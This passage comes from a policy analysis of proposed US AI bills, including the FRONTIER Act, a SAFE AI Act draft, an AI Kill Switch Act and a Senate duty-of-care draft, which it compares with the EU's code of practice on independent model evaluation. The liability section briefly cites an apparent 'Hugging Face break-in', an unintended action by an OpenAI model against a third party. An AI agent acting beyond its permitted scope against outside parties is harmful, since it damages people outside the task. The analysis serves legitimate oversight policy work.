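A limit on capabilities, such as an order from CAISI that a developer improve its models no more than twice as fast as in an earlier period, would be hard to enforce. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain for anyone to say with confidence whether the company would have been over that limit. Limits on inputs would be easier to check. CAISI could cap the computing power that AI agents use for research without a person reviewing their work, and measure their usage from the company's own records. But a developer could still speed up by finding more efficient methods.

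The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would normally have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, which is difficult when OpenAI holds most of the evidence. If the final text removed that burden, developers would have a strong financial reason to contain their agents, even where regulators had written no rule.

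Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. That is a long time at the current pace of AI development, but assessments under the FRONTIER Act might not start any sooner. If both became law on 1 July 2027, most of the SAFE AI Act would apply from January 2029, while the first IVO report might not arrive until that September. The revision could shorten that delay, and Congress should make sure it does.

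The draft could still change a good deal. When the outline came out, Beyer said he and his colleagues were still seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees.

### Narrower proposals and a Senate draft

Some alternatives would not replace the FRONTIER Act. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

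The July bill would punish a developer for disobeying an order but would not require it to prepare to obey one. Congress could fill this gap by adding the Kill Switch Act's requirement to any of the three larger bills.

Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a duty generally means they are legally required to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws.

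Preemption remains unsettled, even though the three main bills agree on it. A final compromise might well combine a power to block models, which all these proposals include, with some preemption of state law to win Republican votes. The July bill's narrower clause could then return as the middle position.

### What the European Union expects

The European Union already expects some outside evaluation. According to CSIS, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act" to cover generative models. The AI Act now places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but any developer that offers such a model in Europe,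 including an American company, must meet the duties.

Under the code, a developer should have qualified independent evaluators test such a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer has searched early and in good faith but found no qualified evaluator.

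| | EU code of practice | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer |
| Does the evaluator need a government licence? | No | Yes |
| What does the evaluator judge? | Mainly the model's risks | The model, its safeguards and the company's governance |
| What if no evaluator is available? | The developer can go ahead without one | The duty starts only after the first suitable licence |

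The European approach is better timed to a new model's release, because a developer has to report its risk assessment to the EU's AI Office around the time the model goes on the market. The July bill would give an outside assessor a much broader job and send the assessor's report straight to the government. Europe's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is practical but easy to abuse, since a developer could offer terms that few evaluators would accept and then report that it had found nobody.

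European regulators can also test a model themselves and impose larger fines. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. Fines for a single continuing violation under the July bill would take more than four years to reach that amount at the usual rate of $1 million a day.
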